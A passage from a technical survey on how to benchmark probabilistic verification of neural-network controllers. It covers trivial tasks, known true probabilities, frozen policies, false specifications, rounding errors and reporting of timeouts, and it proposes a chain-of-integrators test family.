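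The water sewage problem shows that a good comparison is possible. Four tools calculated the probability of the same rare event under the same parameters, and their answers mostly agreed to within 20%, even for probabilities near one in a million. Agreement this close also exposes small errors. In one setting, ProbReach's upper bound was $1.48 \cdot 10^{-4}$, while hpnmg calculated $1.54 \cdot 10^{-4}$ with an estimated error of only $3 \cdot 10^{-8}$, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

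### Why certificate papers reuse each other's systems

Papers on neural certificates have mostly taken their systems, such as the linear system and Nine Rooms, from earlier papers on the same topic. This is probably because a new method has to be compared with the previous one, which comes with code for its own systems, and because the ARCH-COMP problems would take more work to adapt. Many problems in the stochastic category have discrete modes, complex temporal specifications or unbounded noise, and several require finding the best possible controller instead of checking a given one. Most problems in the neural-network category run in continuous time and would need a noise model.

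Papers reuse benchmark systems but change them from one paper to the next, so their results are not fully comparable. Reuse also means that a new method may be tested only on systems that suited earlier methods.

The simplified patrol robot may be the easiest benchmark to start with. It has two variables, discrete time, Gaussian noise and a reach-avoid specification, and lacks only a neural policy. It would still be harder than collision avoidance because, with both state spaces scaled to the same width, a unit of action moves the patrol robot up to seven times as far and the noise is about four times as strong. Publishing a trained policy for it, with fixed weights and a stated horizon, would let researchers test certificate methods and the existing grid-based tools on the same problem.

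## How to tell whether a benchmark tests a verification method

A verifier may report success on a benchmark because the method is good, the problem is easy, or the verifier has a bug, and a table of runtimes does not show which. Seven questions help distinguish these cases.

### Is the task trivial?

The cheapest check is to simulate a policy that does nothing, a few constant actions and a simple linear rule. On the standard layout of the linear system, a linear rule reaches the target in one step. Cao and colleagues use an example with no control input at all:

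$$x' = 0.6\,x + 0.05\,y + 0.01\,\omega_1, \qquad y' = 0.6\,y + 0.005\,\omega_2 .$$

The system starts with $0.1 \le |x| \le 0.15$ and $|y| \le 0.1$, and must reach $[-0.1, 0.1]^2$ without leaving $[-0.6, 0.6]^2$. After one step, $|x|$ is at most 0.105 and $|y|$ is at most 0.065. The system reaches the target within two steps, whatever the noise. The true probability of success is therefore 1, but the neural certificates were only required to guarantee probabilities of at least 0.6 and 0.8.

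The certificate can be trivial too. Let $m$ be the larger of $|x|$ and $|y|$, and take

$$V = \left(\frac{m}{0.15}\right)^{10} .$$

$V$ is at most 1 on initial states and at least $4^{10}$, or just over a million, on unsafe ones. Outside the target, each step reduces $m$ by at least 25%, so $V$ always decreases. The proof of $\rho = 0.999999$ therefore takes only one line.

A task that is easy to control can still test a verifier. Most of the verifiers failed on the hard layout of the linear system, even though it also has a one-line controller. But success on such a task isn't evidence that a method can find good policies.

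### Is the true probability of success known?

A certified bound of 0.9 is excellent if the true probability is 0.91 and poor if it is 1. Simulation can usually settle which. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $N$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^N$. To show at 95% confidence that failures are rarer than $p$, this has to be at most 0.05, which gives

$$N \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \ \approx\ \frac{3}{p} .$$

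Showing that a controller fails less than once in 100 runs takes 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it fails less than once in a million takes about 3 million. If one run fails, showing the 1-in-100 limit takes about 470 runs in total.

Three million runs of 20 steps each need 60 million policy evaluations. This is a practical amount of computation, since one verifier pass over the collision avoidance benchmark can already involve 23 million noise cells.

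The choice of starting states matters more than the number of runs, because random starts measure only the average failure rate. A policy that always fails from a thousandth of the initial set still has a 74% chance of passing 300 runs from random starts. It is better to search for bad starting states first and then sample many runs from the worst one.

Certificates can also bound the success probability from above. If a non-negative function is at least 1 on the target and never increases on average before the system reaches the target or fails, its value at a starting state is an upper bound on the probability of success from there. Cao and colleagues derive a more general version by reversing the inequalities in one of their conditions. If the upper bound is 0.95 and the certified lower bound is 0.92, the lower bound is at most 0.03 below the true probability. If the lower bound exceeds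 the upper bound, at least one of the proofs is wrong.

On many classic benchmarks, a good policy satisfies the specification with probability 1. Raising the probability threshold on these benchmarks shows when a method can no longer verify the policy, but there is no threshold at which it should fail. If the true probability is, say, 0.97, a sound method should fail at any threshold above 0.97.

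### Is the policy fixed?

Badings and colleagues state two problems. In policy verification, the method must determine whether a given policy meets the specification. In policy synthesis, it may return any policy that does. They say they effectively solve policy synthesis, because their learner updates the policy along with the certificate, though at a tenth of the certificate's learning rate.

The difference matters to anyone who already has a controller, because a synthesized one may behave differently in ways the specification doesn't cover, such as energy use.

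Collision avoidance shows how retraining can hide the difficulty of verifying a given policy. The rule $u_i = -\mathrm{clip}(5x_i, -1, 1)$ succeeds with probability 1, and so does the much steeper rule $u_i = -\mathrm{clip}(50x_i, -1, 1)$. Under the steeper rule, the system overshoots near the centre but never goes near the obstacles and eventually lands in the target. With the split formula, the margin is $4\,L_V$ for the first rule and $13\,L_V$ for the second, so the second needs about ten times as many cells for the same certificate. A verifier given the steep rule has to handle those extra cells, which a learner that may change the policy can avoid by flattening the rule.

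The remedy is to run each benchmark twice, once with the policy frozen and once with it free to change, and to report how much it changed. If only the second run succeeds, the original policy may violate the specification, or it may satisfy the specification but be hard to certify. We can tell which from the original policy's true probability of success.

### Are some of the specifications false?

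If every specification in a collection is true, a program that always answers "verified" gets a perfect score. This problem has come up in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition that asks tools to prove properties of a neural network for all inputs in some region. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2026 rules, which award 10 points for a correct answer and deduct 150 for a wrong one. But the organizers generally don't know the right answer, so they can penalize a false "verified" only if another tool finds a counterexample.

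Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* from test problems whose answers they know. They trained 26 small classifiers to misclassify chosen inputs and classify nearly all others correctly. They kept a planted error only if strong automated attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, failed to find it. This left 206 hidden counterexamples. They also included problems without planted errors, so that a tool's developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

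The test exposed bugs in three established verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, wrongly verified all nine false properties of one network. Both relied on the same software library, which mishandled a type of layer that averages neighbouring values. Agreement between verifiers is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

The version of SoundnessBench in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) contained only false properties. It still catches accidental bugs, but a tool that never answers "verified" would pass, so a benchmark should include both true and false properties.

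False specifications for noisy systems have to be constructed differently from those for deterministic systems, because one crash doesn't disprove a claim of 99% success. The simplest way is to set the required success probability above the true one. If a policy succeeds 97% of the time, no verification method should be able to certify that it succeeds at least 98% of the time.

A planted fault is a harder test. Take the short rule for the pendulum and add to its action

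$$b(x) = \max\big(0,\ 0.2 - 200\,(|x_1 - 0.25| + |x_2 - 0.25|)\big).$$

A ReLU network can compute this fault with five extra neurons. At the initial state $(0.25, 0.25)$, which is outside the target, the fault raises the next velocity from about $-0.13$ to about 1.5. The box's velocity limit is 0.7, so the pendulum is certain to leave the box. If leaving the box counts as failure, the specification is false at every positive threshold. But the faulty patch covers only 1/180,000 of the initial set, so simulation from random starts would probably miss it.

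The fault raises the policy's Lipschitz constant from 0.16 to about 200, so a sound verifier will either reject the policy or run out of time. A verifier that estimates the constant from sampled slopes may well miss the fault and certify the policy. The test works only if the policy is frozen, because further training could remove the fault.

### Rounding errors

A proof about a neural network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows how to use this mismatch to find inputs that contradict a verifier's claims. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the minimal example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of operations, which can vary between machines. Szász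 et al. built networks whose behaviour changes with such details, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

How much the difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic matters depends on the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that is itself formally verified and computes in exact arithmetic. On three ordinarily trained image classifiers, its guarantees failed only for tiny changes to the input, between about $4 \cdot 10^{-8}$ and $2 \cdot 10^{-6}$. Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of one classifier and subtracted the effect in the next layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but single-precision numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so the network loses much of the detail. Its accuracy stayed at 98%, but 24 of the 9,549 test images certified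 as safe at the standard size of change had counterexamples.

A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every bound outwards. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a tool that does this, but only on a CPU, and users can turn it off for speed. The resulting bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic, but may not hold for the network as it runs on a machine.

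A verifier can easily account for the remaining gap between a controller's deployed and ideal actions if the size of the gap is known. If the two actions never differ by more than $e$, the certificate's value at the next state changes by at most $L_V L_{f,u}\,e$, which the verifier can add to its margin. On the pendulum, with $L_V = 120$, $L_{f,u} = 8.4$ and $e = 10^{-6}$, the extra margin is about 0.001. Murray's method provides such a bound $e$ for ReLU networks.

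Rounding error is a further risk when certificate values are large. For $\rho = 0.999999$, a RASM has to reach a million, where single precision can't represent a decrease much smaller than 0.06. A logRASM only has to reach 13.8, where neighbouring single-precision numbers are about a millionth apart. The margin $\tau K$ will usually be much larger than either error, so rounding matters mainly for cells that barely pass.

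Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem. According to Ladner and colleagues, in 2026 only a counterexample that met the exact specification could overturn another tool's proof.

### Does only one thing change at a time?

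The two layouts of the linear system pass this test, but the step from the linear system to the triple integrator fails it because it adds a noise variable, narrows the box and changes the starting mesh as well as adding a state variable. The tenfold increase in runtime therefore can't be due to dimension alone.

Even if nothing else in the equations changes, stronger noise can lower the bound in two ways. It makes the verifier's averages less precise, and it may also make the system more dangerous. To separate these effects, the experimenter has to stay in a range where the true probability of safety doesn't change, or measure it at every setting. Retraining the policy for each setting adds another difference.

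### Are failures, time limits and tuning reported?

Testing on ten seeds is better than testing on one, but it still gives limited evidence. Badings and colleagues allow two timeouts in ten, so a method that succeeds on 70% of seeds still passes 38% of the time. Even ten successes out of ten show only, at 95% confidence, that the success rate is above 74%.

Counting timeouts differently can reverse a ranking. On collision avoidance at $\rho = 0.8$, the table lists 69 seconds for logRASMs with tighter Lipschitz bounds and 107 seconds for logRASMs without them. But two of the ten runs with tighter bounds hit the 30-minute limit. The 69-second average must exclude them, since they alone would raise it to 360 seconds. Counting each timeout as 30 minutes gives an average of 415 seconds, which makes the method with tighter bounds almost four times as slow as the one without. Two timeouts in ten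 runs may be bad luck, so this entry doesn't show which method is faster. A table should give the number of successes and the median time, with timeouts counted as the longest runs.

Tuning is harder to report. Badings and colleagues explain which settings they tuned and which they took unchanged from earlier work. It would also help to know how many settings they tried and how long they spent trying them. A stricter test is to tune a method on some layouts and report results only on others.

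A benchmark also needs a rule for hardware when the methods it compares run on different kinds of machine. VNN-COMP lets each team choose from computers of equal cost, including one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card. The same rule would be a reasonable way to compare a grid verifier that needs a graphics card with a polynomial solver that doesn't.

### Is there a baseline of another kind?

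Badings and colleagues mainly compare four variants of one method, which can't show whether neural certificates are a good way to solve these problems.

The obvious alternative is a finite abstraction, which divides the state space into cells, bounds the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, and computes the probability of success from those bounds. With two variables, this often takes little computation. For the linear system under the rule $u = -0.8\,x_1$, a grid of 90,000 cells has at most about 20 possible successors per cell, so there are fewer than two million transitions.

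Some of the tools already exist. Abate and colleagues describe IMPaCT as accepting user-defined noise distributions, so the triangular noise in the certificate papers need not prevent its use. A neural policy might prevent it, but many of these benchmarks also have a one-line policy that any tool can use.

If an abstraction quickly proves that the system is safe with probability at least 0.999 where a certificate proves only 0.9, the weak bound comes from the certificate method. If both bounds are weak, the next things to check are the policy and the specification. A single certificate for all time steps can also give a loose bound for a perfectly safe system, and an abstraction that tracks the remaining time would reveal this.

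### A small test family

A family of artificial systems can meet most of these demands at once. Take $n$ integrators in a chain, each with its own action:

$$x_i' = x_i + \kappa\,x_{i+1} + u_i + \sigma\,\omega_i, \qquad x_{n+1} = 0 .$$

The coupling $\kappa \ge 0$ sets how strongly each variable affects the one before it, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The disturbances are independent and triangular on $[-1, 1]$. The policy is fixed at $u_i = -0.2\,x_i$, which a small ReLU network can represent exactly, so the closed-loop system is

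$$x_i' = 0.8\,x_i + \kappa\,x_{i+1} + \sigma\,\omega_i .$$

The state space is $[-1, 1]^n$. Initially $x_1$ lies in $[0.15, 0.2]$ and the other variables in $[-0.1, 0.1]$. The target is $x_1 \le 0.05$ and the unsafe set is $x_1 \ge 0.2 + \delta$, so $\delta$ is the distance from the initial states to the obstacle. If $\kappa + \sigma \le 0.18$, the family has several useful properties:

- **The state never leaves the box.** No variable can exceed $0.8 + \kappa + \sigma$, which is below 1. Starting from the initial set, no variable can even reach 0.9.
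- **The worst initial state is known.** Raising any variable can only raise later values of $x_1$. The worst start is therefore the corner where every variable is as high as possible, and simulation can concentrate on that one state.
- **Some variables can be irrelevant.** At $\kappa = 0$, only $x_1$ affects success. A one-dimensional calculation then gives the true probability almost exactly for any $n$.

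The first three sweeps below use a distant obstacle, $\delta = 0.7$, for which the true probability is 1 throughout.

| Sweep | Other settings | True probability | What a worse result points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ from 1 to 5 | $\kappa = 0$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.7$ | 1 | the cost of variables that don't matter |
| $\kappa$ from 0 to 0.08 | $n = 3$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.7$ | 1 | trouble with coupling |
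| $\sigma$ from 0.01 to 0.18 | $n = 2$, $\kappa = 0$, $\delta = 0.7$ | 1 | imprecise averages over the noise |
| $\delta$ from 0.7 to 0.3 | $n = 2$, $\kappa = 0$, $\sigma = 0.1$ | 1 | trouble with steep certificates |
| $\rho$ from 0.8 to 0.999999 | $n = 2$, $\kappa = 0$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $\delta = 0.02$ | below 0.92 | steepness at first, then a false specification |

In the sweep over $n$, a uniform grid with a mesh of 0.04 has 2,500 cells for two variables, 422,000 for three and 100 million for four. A method that detected that the extra variables were irrelevant would hardly slow down. Since each variable also has its own noise, a second version should put noise on $x_1$ alone. At $\kappa = 0$ this leaves the true probability unchanged and separates the effect of adding variables from the effect of adding noise.

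The coupling sweep starts with independent variables, where a certificate in $x_1$ alone is enough. As the coupling strength $\kappa$ grows, the certificate may have to include the other variables. Methods that certify each variable separately should do well when $\kappa$ is small and worse as it increases.

Moving the obstacle from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the smallest possible Lipschitz constant of a RASM at $\rho = 0.99$ from 141 to 330. The system still can't reach the obstacle because $x_1$ always stays below 0.5, so any difficulty is in the proof.

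With the obstacle at 0.02, a collision is possible. From the worst initial state, $x_1$ moves to $0.16 + 0.1\,\omega_1$ and hits the obstacle if $\omega_1 \ge 0.6$. The probability of this is $\frac12 \cdot 0.4^2 = 0.08$ in the first step alone, so a verifier that certifies a threshold above 0.92 is unsound. At $\kappa = 0.08$, the first-step risk rises to 0.115 and the highest possible bound falls to 0.885.

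For every setting, a paper should report the certified bound next to the true or simulated probability, the number of successes out of the seeds tried, and the median time. The number of cells and the Lipschitz bounds help explain the times. Repeating the runs with a free policy would show how much retraining helps.

The family includes only linear systems, and the obstacle lies behind the starting point, so the policy never has to go around anything. The hard layout of the linear system suggests that detours are a large part of the difficulty, so it would be a good benchmark to use alongside this family.

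### Why small benchmarks are worth keeping

Zhou and colleagues defend small, artificial test cases by comparing them to fuzzing, where programmers feed software strange but simple inputs to find bugs. Large networks often make a verifier time out before it gives an answer, and a test that ends this way can't reveal wrong answers.

Mistakes are also easier to see in small systems. With two variables, one can plot the certificate, the failed cells and the simulated paths in the same picture, where a misprinted obstacle such as the drone's would be obvious. A fine grid also gives near-exact answers in two dimensions but is infeasible in eight.

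Performance on small benchmarks can't predict performance on large ones. Showing that a method scales requires testing it across a range of dimensions, with the true probability known at each one.
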